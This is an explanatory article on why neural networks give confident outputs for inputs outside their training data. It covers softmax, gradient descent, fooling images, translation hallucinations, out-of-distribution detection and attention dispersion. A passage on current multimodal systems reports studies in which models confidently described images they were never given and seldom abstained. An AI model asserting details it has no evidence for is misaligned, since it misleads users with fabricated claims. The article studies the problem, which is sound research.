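# Why neural networks answer confidently on inputs they were never trained for: softmax outputs, gradient descent and high-dimensional interpolation

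## What happens when a network meets an input with no right answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets using examples. A classifier is a network that picks one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" for a photograph or "7" for a handwritten digit. Every training example pairs an input with its correct label, so during training the network receives only inputs that have a right answer. After training, it can also receive inputs that have none. If someone gives a digit classifier a photograph of a shoe, it will return a digit, sometimes with a probability close to 100%.

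### From an input to a probability

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list goes to the next layer. An image enters as a list of pixel values. The list that leaves the last hidden layer, just before the output layer, gives the image's position in what researchers call feature space. The output layer uses that position to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative.

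A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With K labels and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of label i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Softmax exponentiates each logit to make it positive, then divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The network's "confidence" is a technical term for the largest of these probabilities and doesn't imply a state of mind.

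Training also needs a measure of error. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0 when that probability is 100%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Gradient descent then lowers the average loss in small steps. Each step calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The calculation uses only the training examples, so a shoe that is not among them has no effect on it.

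All of this fits into a network small enough to work out by hand. Its inputs are points with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and its labels are A and B. The training data consist of two points, (1, 0) with the label A and (−1, 0) with the label B. The network computes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

and gives the remaining probability to B. This is softmax for two labels, with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ as the logit of A and zero as the logit of B. It has no hidden layer, but models of this form do real work: Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used one, with a weight for every pixel and an added constant, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of them.

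Suppose the weights after training are w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0.1. w₁ grew because the two training points differ in x₁, while w₂ kept its small starting value because x₂ is zero in both. At (1, 0) the logit is 5 and the network gives A a probability of 99.3%, and at (−1, 0) the logit is −5 and B gets the same probability. The loss on each point is below 0.01, so the network is nearly perfect by the only measure that training uses. The formula also assigns a probability to every other point in the plane, including points that we define as neither A nor B.

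### Images that evolution made

The best-known demonstration on full-sized classifiers, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), began as an attempt to evolve recognisable pictures. It used LeNet, a small network trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, and AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. An evolutionary algorithm kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, mutated it and ran the result through the classifier. The new image replaced the stored one in every class where the classifier gave it a higher probability. No person judged the images during this process.

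The evolutionary algorithm represented the images in two ways. In one, mutations changed each pixel value independently, which produced images resembling television static. In the other, the algorithm evolved a small function that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

On MNIST, both methods produced images that look nothing like digits but that LeNet labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The static images reached that level in fewer than 50 generations. High scores were harder to reach on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median score of the static images across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although evolution found an image that scored 99% or more for 45 classes. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's scores for natural photographs.

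The patterned images had some features of the objects AlexNet labelled them as. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When the researchers erased some copies of a repeated element, confidence in many cases fell slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to the score. A second ImageNet network that differed only in its random starting weights gave the same top label to about 64% of the images, but both networks gave 99% or more in only about 6% of cases.

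Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the fooling images to the training data under their own label, which helped on ImageNet but not on MNIST. On ImageNet, adding a class of 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence score of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, evolution still produced new images that scored 99.99% after each of fifteen rounds of retraining. The researchers suspected that the results differed because patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

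Their explanation was that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible inputs, so the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part the training examples occupy. An image deep inside such a region can score high without resembling any training example. They thought a model that also estimates how probable the input itself is might be harder to fool, but no such model then worked at the scale of ImageNet. However, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reports that some models of this type assign a higher likelihood to abnormal inputs than to normal ones.

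The algorithm selected these images because they scored high. The experiment therefore proves that a classifier can be confident about meaningless images, and that such images are often easy to find, but it can't be used to estimate how a classifier responds to an ordinary photo of a shoe.

### Fluent translations of nothing

Google Translate gave comparable results on inputs that nobody had optimised. In April 2017 the linguistics blog Language Log collected the service's translations of short character sequences typed repeatedly. In the post *A long short-term memory of Gertrude Stein*, the input is a meaningless pair of Thai characters. The service translated one copy of the pair as "What" and eighteen copies as "This is how it is supposed to be." The sentence stayed the same for a few more copies, then changed when another was added. In the post *What a tangled web they weave*, repeated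 Japanese characters became "It is a good thing to see and do." A third post, *The standard deduckling*, records strings of random vowels that the service identified as Hawaiian and translated into English sentences about data and directories.

A translation network of this kind is a classifier that runs repeatedly, each time choosing the next word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, given the source text and the words it has already produced. Training on real sentence pairs teaches it what English looks like as well as what the source means, and it can still apply what it learned about English when the source means nothing. A researcher told Motherboard much the same, saying that training pushes the system to produce something like human language whatever the input, so a very strange input yields a fluent sentence unconnected to it. Google's spokesperson responded that nonsense put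 into the system produces nonsense, Fortune (2018) reported. But the output did not look like nonsense, so someone who saw only the English would have had no warning that the source was meaningless.

A reader commenting on Language Log's *Electric sheep* supposed that, if the system could report how likely its translation was to be right, the figure would be very low. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that probability was not really an applicable concept for such systems. That goes too far, since the network does compute a probability for each next piece of text. But nobody in the exchange had those numbers, and the translations' fluency is not enough to tell whether the softmax probabilities were high.

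Google later reduced the problem. Caswell and Liang (2020), in *Recent Advances in Google Translate*, call it machine translation hallucination and say that it is common in models with little training data. In their example, the old model translated a repeated Telugu character as the name of an airport in Shenzhen, while the new one writes out the sound, "sh sh sh". Speech recognisers still had a similar problem in July 2021, when Language Log's *Knowing when you don't know* described three commercial systems that were set to English and given a French sentence. All three produced strings of mostly English words without signalling a problem.

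Current systems behave similarly. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept both text and images by asking about an image without supplying it. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested described visual details of the missing image, without expressing doubt, over 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The study measured confidence by the models' wording and did not measure softmax probabilities. *VisionTrap* (2025) used questions that no image could answer, and LLaVA, another model of this type, failed to abstain in 99% of cases when given a list of options. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the training loss never supervises the response to a blank or unrelated image, and it penalizes a model little for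 ignoring the image when the answer is predictable from the question alone.

### Answering, answering confidently, and answering falsely

A classifier always returns a label, even when none of its labels is right for the input. That doesn't explain high confidence, because the label returned can have a low probability. With 1,000 labels, the most probable one could in principle have a probability barely above 0.1%.

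Whether an answer is false is a separate question from whether the input has a right answer. Goodfellow and colleagues altered MNIST digits by small amounts chosen to raise the loss, and a simple softmax classifier then mislabelled 99.9% of them with an average confidence of 79.3%, although each altered digit still had a right answer. A model can also answer correctly when the evidence for the answer is absent. On six standard benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. When the researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly.

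Here, an input is undefined if none of the classifier's labels is correct for it, and defined if it has a correct output and is of the kind that the training data cover. A shoe is undefined for a digit classifier. A 7 scratched into wet cement and photographed at dusk is only unfamiliar, because "7" is still the correct label even though MNIST may contain nothing like it. Both inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they are unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data, but they call for opposite behaviour. A good classifier should label the 7. Salehi and colleagues say the goal for inputs that differ in meaning from every known category is to detect them and make no prediction.

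Whether an input has a right answer depends on which outputs the network can give. The French sentence has a correct transcription, but an English recogniser can't produce it. If a classifier has a class for fooling images, a fooling image has a correct label. A translator that can write "sh sh sh" has a defensible output for a repeated Telugu character, so the Telugu input seems more like the 7 in cement than like the shoe.

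*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses MNIST to explain a related, standard distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. A stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 calls for aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from classes that truly overlap. A picture of clothing calls for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how to handle such an input. Training can teach aleatoric uncertainty directly. If our two-weight network were trained on the same point labelled A half the time and B half the time, the loss on that point would be lowest at 50%. Training can't teach epistemic uncertainty in a comparable way if the data contain no undefined inputs. Yet Pearce and colleagues note that softmax confidence does moderately well at flagging unfamiliar images, which any adequate explanation has to account for.

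### The candidate explanations

The proposals come from separate literatures, and several could be true together.

- Softmax divides a total probability of one among a fixed list of outputs, and an undefined input belongs to none of them.
- Gradient descent adjusts weights only through their effect on training inputs, so it may leave the response to other inputs to the starting weights and to side effects of what the network did learn.
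- In many common networks the logits keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, and confidence grows with them.
- A network fits one continuous function to its training points, and an input that lies between or beyond them receives whatever value the function happens to take there.
- Training makes room for features that help to separate the labels, so an undefined input may land on the same place in feature space as a defined one, where no later layer can tell them apart.
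- For language models in particular, training and testing may reward a specific answer more than an admission of ignorance.

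## How the softmax layer forces a choice among fixed outputs

Softmax turns a network's scores, called logits, into probabilities, and its formula forces all of the probability onto the known classes. Shah (2026) makes the common argument in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* that this constraint causes models to assign high confidence to unrelated inputs. Whether the constraint is enough to produce high confidence depends on the logits.

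### What the formula keeps and what it loses

Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so every label gets some probability and the total is exactly one. When a digit classifier receives a photo of a shoe, it splits the full 100% among the ten digits because it has no other output. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, call this a closed-world assumption.

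Dividing the probability of label i by that of label j gives exp(z_i − z_j), so softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and that factor cancels. The logits (10, 0, 0) and (110, 100, 100) therefore both give the first label a probability of 99.99%. This is why the two-weight network could keep the logit of B at zero without restricting the probabilities it could output.

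If we read a logit as the amount of evidence for a label, the first case has evidence for only one label, while the second has a great deal for all three. Softmax gives the same output for both because the top logit leads by 10 in each. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which the logits (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50) both produce a top probability of 70%. The paper treats the second prediction as much more confident, but its logits are close to the first set with 0.42 added to each. That shift may not mean anything, because cross-entropy loss is calculated from the softmax probabilities and doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount, so training doesn't directly determine what a logit's absolute size means.

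Multiplying all the logits by the same number changes the probabilities. The logits (2, 1, 0) give the first label a probability of 66.5%. Multiplying them by 5 raises it to 99.3%, and multiplying them by 0.2 lowers it to 40.2%. Researchers sometimes divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below one increases the highest probability, and a temperature above one brings the probabilities closer together.

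A network can produce the same effect without anyone setting a temperature. Apart from an added constant, each logit is the length of the input's feature vector times the length of the label's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Pearce and colleagues point out that the length of the feature vector therefore acts as an inverse temperature. If two inputs have feature vectors in the same direction but one vector is twice as long, the longer vector produces logits twice as large and higher confidence.

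### A forced answer can have low confidence

If all the logits are equal, softmax gives each label a probability of 1/K, or 10% each for ten digits. The two-weight network gives A and B 50% each at every point on the line 5x₁ + 0.1x₂ = 0. So softmax can represent complete uncertainty about which label is correct, but it can't represent "none of them".

High confidence needs a large gap. If the top logit exceeds all the others by g, and the others are equal, the confidence is

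1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−g)).

With ten labels, softmax gives 99% confidence when the top score is 6.8 higher than the others, assuming the others are equal. With 1,000 labels, the same gap gives only 47%, and 99% requires a gap of 11.5. The layers before softmax produce these scores. Training widens the gap for the training inputs because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but softmax doesn't require a wide gap for an unfamiliar input, such as a shoe shown to a network that wasn't trained on shoes.

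Experiments that keep softmax and change the training confirm this. Outlier Exposure adds unrelated images to the training data and penalises the network unless it gives them equal probabilities for every label. Liu, Owens and colleagues tested it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured AUROC, the probability that the network is less confident on a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image than on a random familiar one, where 50% is chance. Averaged over six sets of OOD images, Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 90.9% to 98.3%, while the error rate on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

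Even without outliers in the training data, networks with the same softmax layer can differ considerably in how confidently they label unfamiliar images. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. With ordinary cross-entropy loss, some random starting points led to highly confident labels for the house numbers and others did not. When the evenness of the softmax probabilities was used as the score, a different loss raised the average AUROC from 88.4% to 94.9%. However, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared cross-entropy with three other training objectives in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* and found that cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC overall.

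### Selecting or sampling one output

A classifier usually returns only the label with the highest probability. This discards the confidence, so the scores (0.4, 0.2, 0) and (10, 5, 0) produce the same label. A digit classifier will return a digit with a probability of 10.1% if the other nine each have just under 10%.

Some systems draw an output at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If ten digits are equally likely, repeated draws will vary, but each draw gives one digit. Language models commonly generate text this way, one piece at a time, so a definite statement can come from nearly equal probabilities. A person who sees only one output can't tell whether its probability was high.

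A system can avoid the forced choice without replacing softmax by declining to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. A threshold of 50% would reject the logits (0.4, 0.2, 0) and accept (10, 5, 0). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) uses the term novelty rejection for declining inputs that are very different from the training data. A confidence threshold achieves this only if such inputs get lower confidence than familiar ones, so a network that is highly confident on an unfamiliar input will still answer.

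### The energy score

If the trouble is that softmax loses the absolute size of the logits, then a score that keeps it should do much better on the same network. Liu and colleagues proposed such a score:

log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The "energy" of an input is minus this quantity, so low energy is supposed to mark a familiar input. The score is 10.0 for (10, 0, 0) and 110.0 for (110, 100, 100), two sets of logits that softmax can't tell apart. It also has a simple relation to confidence. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows that

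log(confidence) = top logit − log(summed exponentials).

Familiar inputs tend to have both a higher top logit and a higher sum, so the subtraction removes some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number get confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

The average improvement was smaller than this example suggests. On the CIFAR-10 network, the energy score raised AUROC from 90.9% to 91.9% and did worse than softmax confidence on two of the six OOD sets. The difference was large at the threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, where softmax confidence also accepted 51.0% of the OOD images and the energy score accepted 33.0%. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%.

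In later comparisons, too, restoring the information that softmax discards gave mixed results and left much of the problem unsolved. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found that scores based on logits tended to do slightly better than softmax scores. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested networks that each specialised in one kind of image. On food photographs, the energy score, which is computed from the logits, reached an AUROC of 87.4%, against 79.4% for softmax confidence. On rocks, both were close to 56%, while a score based on distance from the training data in feature space reached 78.3%, so the rock network's features contained useful information that neither of the other scores recovered from the logits.

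### Independent sigmoid outputs

Another way to test softmax is to stop the labels from competing. A sigmoid turns each logit into a separate probability,

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)),

so each output answers its own yes-or-no question: is this a 7, is this an 8, and so on. The probabilities need not add up to one. For each training image, the loss pushes the correct output towards one and all the others towards zero. The two-weight network uses the same formula, but there the probability that A does not get goes to B. With independent sigmoids, it goes to "not A", which commits the network to nothing else.

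| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Largest sigmoid output | Log of summed exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 99.99% | almost 100% | 10.0 |
| (110, 100, 100) | 99.99% | almost 100% | 110.0 |
| (−100, −110, −110) | 99.99% | almost 0% | −100.0 |
| (−5, −5, −5) | 33.3% | 0.7% | −3.9 |
| (5, 5, −5) | 50.0% | 99.3% | 5.7 |

Suppose a network represents each class by a point in feature space and uses minus the distance to that point as the logit. An input at distances of 100, 110 and 110 has logits of −100, −110 and −110, which show that it is far from every class. Softmax discards this information and gives the nearest class a probability of 99.99%. Padhy and colleagues trained networks of this kind on a two-dimensional problem with ten classes. With softmax, uniform confidence extended over infinite regions away from the data. High confidence stayed near the training data when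 they replaced softmax with twice the sigmoid of minus the distance, which equals one at the class's own point and falls towards zero with distance.

Replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each label allows a network to give every label a low score, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so for unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary logits don't measure distance from the training data, and nothing in training a digit classifier requires an image of a shoe to get low logits for all ten digits.

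Padhy and colleagues also compared softmax and sigmoid networks on corrupted photographs, which are unfamiliar but still have correct labels. The sigmoid networks were about as accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. When the researchers mixed CIFAR-100 photographs with OOD images, the sigmoid networks made fewer confident errors. But the distance-based version did poorly on AUROC because it gave similarly low confidence to OOD images and to familiar images it had misclassified. It was also hard to train on ImageNet.

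Sigmoids have a weakness too. In the last row of the table, two labels both score 99.3%, so the largest output looks confident even though the two labels are tied. *SLOVA* (2022) avoids this by using the probability that one label applies and all the others do not. For (5, 5, −5), that probability is only about 0.7% if we treat the outputs as independent.

*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) found a similar benefit and drawback in networks that keep adjusting to unlabelled images while in use. Replacing softmax with sigmoids in Tent, one method for doing this, improved OOD detection in every setting tested. The loss of accuracy was below 1% in most cases but larger when half of the images were OOD.

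### A label for "none of these"

The most direct remedy is to add a reject class, an extra label for inputs that fit none of the others. The probabilities still sum to one, but the network can now assign probability to the reject class when it is shown a shoe.

Adding a "none of these" label doesn't help if the training data contain no examples of it. The derivative of cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong label's logit equals that label's probability, which is always positive. "None of these" is wrong for every training example, so each step of gradient descent pushes its logit down on those examples, and no example pushes it up. The network learns to give the label a low probability, and it probably does so for shoes too, because the same weights produce the logit for every input.

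Examples of undefined inputs can be used to train the extra class, but they have to represent the inputs that come later. Nguyen and colleagues' extra class for fooling images helped on ImageNet and failed on MNIST. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) recommends a reject class but offers no guarantee that training will make it cover the space far from the data. How well the class works depends on how closely the added examples follow the boundary of the familiar data, and the paper acknowledges that an earlier experiment found a reject class worse than training for low confidence. Far from the data, a suitable formula can replace the examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives the extra class a logit built from squared features, which outgrows the other logits there.

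Shah compared most of these options on photographs of apple leaves, which the networks sorted into four diseases and a healthy class. Every method classified the leaves with a balanced accuracy between 92% and 95%. The out-of-distribution test images showed cars, textures and flowers, and none of them appeared in training. Three of the methods also trained on 1,600 unrelated photographs.

| Method | Unrelated photographs in training | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
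|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score on the same network | No | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Independent sigmoids | No | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Training for a gap in energy | Yes | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Reject class | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The softmax network was usually more confident about a flower than about an apple leaf. The sigmoid network did considerably better, which is the best evidence here that the output layer matters. But it was also trained with a different loss, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from removing the competition between labels. The energy score, which changed only how Shah read the logits, barely helped. Outlier Exposure did better than sigmoids while keeping softmax.

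The reject class, which used sigmoid outputs, performed almost perfectly, but that result is harder to interpret. Shah treats it as an approximate upper bound because the method requires labelled examples of what to reject. Apple leaves also look much alike, so separating them from everything else may be unusually easy. A classifier with 1,000 varied classes would have a harder boundary to learn.

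### Softmax inside attention

Softmax also appears inside transformers, the networks behind most language models, where it becomes less confident as inputs get longer. It is part of an operation called attention, which distributes weight over the items in an input, such as pieces of text called tokens. The network computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for each item. The product of the query with each key gives that item's logit. Softmax turns the logits into coefficients that sum to one, and attention outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by those coefficients. Attention is sharp when a few items get nearly all the weight.

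Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention can't stay sharp as the number of items grows without limit. Suppose that all n logits lie between m and M, and call the difference δ. At a temperature of one, an item's exponential is at most exp(M), and the sum over all n items is at least n·exp(m). No coefficient can therefore exceed

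exp(δ) / n.

If δ stays fixed, this limit falls towards zero as n grows. The calculation is similar to the one for labels, where 99% confidence required a wider gap with 1,000 labels than with ten.

The proof then requires δ to stay bounded. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a finite set. Its ordinary layers are continuous functions, which map a closed, bounded region to another closed, bounded region. Attention only takes weighted averages, which stay within the region that contains the values. The logits therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the input's length, so every coefficient approaches zero as the input gets longer.

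An input may have to be very long before softmax must spread its weight thinly across the tokens. When Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, processed about 4,000 tokens of code, the spread δ averaged 5.69 across its attention heads, the units that each perform one attention operation. At that spread and input length, no token can get more than 7.4% of the weight. But the widest spread was 14.78, for which the formula imposes no limit until the input exceeds 2.6 million tokens, so some heads can still concentrate their weight on a few tokens in any ordinary document.

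The researchers observed the effect directly in a small network with one attention head. Each item in a set had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes, and they trained the network to name the class of the item with the highest priority. The network trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on 16 items to 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The attention coefficients became steadily more even as the sets grew.

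Dispersion probably isn't the only reason for this fall, because the task also gets harder: with more random priorities between 0 and 1, the two highest lie closer together. Lowering the temperature whenever the coefficients were too even raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384. Sharper attention can't help much if the wrong item has the highest logit. The method helped more when Gemma 2B could adapt to it during further training, improving results on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks.

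Replacing softmax may not solve the problem. Veličković and colleagues suggest that their result would not apply to attention without normalisation, including linear attention, though ranking items would become harder. *SEMA* (2025) extends the dispersion argument to other normalised forms of attention and cites evidence that linear attention disperses much faster than softmax. The weights shrink because they are divided by a sum over all the items, so the two papers may cover different versions of linear attention.

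A network can be confident in its final answer even when its attention is dispersed. Veličković and colleagues consider a set containing one large value, a, and many copies of a smaller value, b. When the set is large enough, the coefficient of a becomes too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The average is then the same as for a set containing only b, so the later layers must give both sets the same answer, and at least one of those answers is wrong. If the network is confident that the maximum of the second set is b, it will be just as confident that the maximum of the first set is b.

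## What gradient descent fixes and what it leaves open

Softmax turns a wide gap between logits into high confidence, and training produces that gap. Gradient descent computes every weight change from the training examples, so the formula for that change shows which parts of a network's response the data can influence.

### The gradient of a softmax layer

Consider the output layer alone. It receives a vector x and computes the logit of label k as z_k = w_k · x, where w_k is that label's weight vector and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If c is the correct label, the cross-entropy loss is

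L = −log p_c = −z_c + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Raising z_k changes the last term at the rate exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), which is p_k. It changes −z_c only if k is the correct label, and then at the rate −1. If y_k stands for 1 at the correct label and 0 at every other label, then

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k.

Since z_k is the product w_k · x, the gradient for the weights is

∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) x.

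Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, so each step adds some of the training input x to the correct label's weight vector and subtracts some of x from the others. After any number of steps, each weight vector equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of training inputs.

Undefined inputs contribute nothing to that sum, so training doesn't directly set their outputs, but it still changes them. A step of size η on the training input x changes the logit of label k at another input u by −η(p_k − y_k)(x · u). A photo of a shoe usually has some bright pixels where digits have them, so training on digits also changes the shoe's logits, but no term in the formula compares them with a desired value.

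If x · u is zero for every training input, the logits at u never change. In the two-weight network, w₂ therefore stays at 0.1 however long training lasts. At the point (0, 10) the logit is 1 both before and after training, so the network gives A a probability of 73.1%. If w₂ had started at −0.1, the network would have given B that probability instead. The same can happen in image networks. If a corner pixel is zero in every training image, the first-layer weights that multiply it get no gradient, and the network applies their starting values to a photograph with a bright corner.

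The terms p_k − y_k also sum to zero over the labels. If the layers below stay fixed, the average logit at any input therefore keeps its starting value, and training changes only how the logits spread around that average. In a deep network, x is the feature vector from the last hidden layer, and training also changes the layers that produce it. Updates that move the feature vectors of digits also move those of shoes, so the logits for shoes depend on which features the network learns.

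### Confidence after every label is right

The factor p_k − y_k is zero only if p_k is exactly 0 or 1, which softmax can't produce from finite logits, so a training example keeps contributing to the gradient even after the network labels it correctly.

The two-weight network shows how quickly this raises confidence. At both training points, the derivative of the loss with respect to w₁ is −1/(1 + exp(w₁)). Gradient flow is the version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and under it w₁ grows at the rate

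dw₁/dt = 1 / (1 + exp(w₁)).

Rearranging gives (1 + exp(w₁)) dw₁ = dt. If w₁ starts from zero, integrating both sides gives

t = w₁ + exp(w₁) − 1.

With a step size of 0.1, one unit of t corresponds to about ten steps of ordinary gradient descent. The last two columns of the table give the confidence at two points that we define as neither A nor B.

| w₁ | Time | Training loss | Confidence at (1, 0) | Confidence at (0.3, 2) | Confidence at (0, 10) |
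|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.31 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 152 | 0.0067 | 99.3% | 84.6% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,035 | 0.000045 | 99.995% | 96.1% | 73.1% |

The network labels both training points correctly as soon as w₁ is above zero, and further training only raises its confidence. w₁ takes about 152 units of time to reach 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10, because exp(w₁) soon dominates the formula, making w₁ close to log t. The point (0.3, 2) lies slightly towards A, so the network's confidence there also rises with w₁, although the training examples provide no information about that point.

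The same growth occurs in any linear classifier whose training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector puts every example on the correct side. Lengthening such a vector lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights minimise it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that with small enough steps the weights follow

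w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. The reason is that an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its logit grows. Eventually the examples closest to the boundary supply nearly all of the gradient, and the weights come to point in a direction built from those examples. A version of the theorem covers softmax with any number of labels.

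In the two-weight network, ŵ is (1, 0), and ρ(t) includes w₂, which stays at 0.1. The direction of the weights approaches (1, 0) because w₁ outgrows w₂, but the logit at (0, 10) remains 1. The bias towards a maximum margin therefore doesn't erase the starting weights in directions in which the training data have no component.

The theorem also implies that the logit at an undefined input u grows like (ŵ · u) log t. If training continues forever, confidence at u therefore approaches 100% unless ŵ · u is exactly zero. Real training stops well short of this limit, and a deep network can counteract the growth if unfamiliar inputs produce shorter feature vectors.

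The predicted growth appears in practice. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the length of its last layer's weight vector rose from 13.6 after 50 passes through the data to 27.5 after 4,000. The network's error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its average loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss can rise while the error rate falls because a longer weight vector raises the loss on each image that the network still gets wrong. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would have produced a network with better probabilities but a higher error rate.

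*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the analysis to deep networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. This holds for L-layer networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, if the network has no added constants. Once such a network labels every training example correctly with a low enough loss, the length of its weight vector grows like (log t)^(1/L). The logits scale with the Lth power of that length, so they again grow like log t. The margin relative to the size of the weights also tends to rise, but the proof guarantees only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, which points that are not maxima can also satisfy.

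In one MNIST experiment, Lyu and Li increased the step size as the loss fell, and the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. A loss that small requires the correct logit to exceed every other logit by more than 1,800. The longer training that inflates confidence also made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the input.

A network's weights can grow without its logits growing. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, prove that networks with certain smooth activation functions can approach a perfect fit to a polynomial only as their weights go to infinity, even though their outputs approach fixed, finite targets. With cross-entropy, a perfect fit also requires infinite gaps between logits, because the target probabilities are 0 and 1.

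### Lowering the loss by scaling the logits

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found the same growth while studying grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. They define "naive loss minimisation" as a change to the weights that lowers the training loss by multiplying the logits for every possible input by a constant greater than one. This keeps every predicted label the same but has the same effect as lowering the softmax temperature, so it can raise confidence on undefined inputs as well as familiar ones.

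In the networks that Lyu and Li analysed, lengthening the whole weight vector has exactly this effect. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo 113 and compared the direction of the updates with that of the existing weights. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the cosine of the angle between the two rose as high as 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction) in the output layers. Networks with added constants behaved much like those without, although the theory doesn't strictly cover them.

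Logits may not grow at every input, even when the cosine between the weights and their next update is near one. If the two-weight network has weights (5, 0.1) and its next update points along (1, 0), the cosine is 0.9998, but the update doesn't change the logit at (0, 10). The updates scale the logits where inputs resemble the training data and may leave them unchanged elsewhere.

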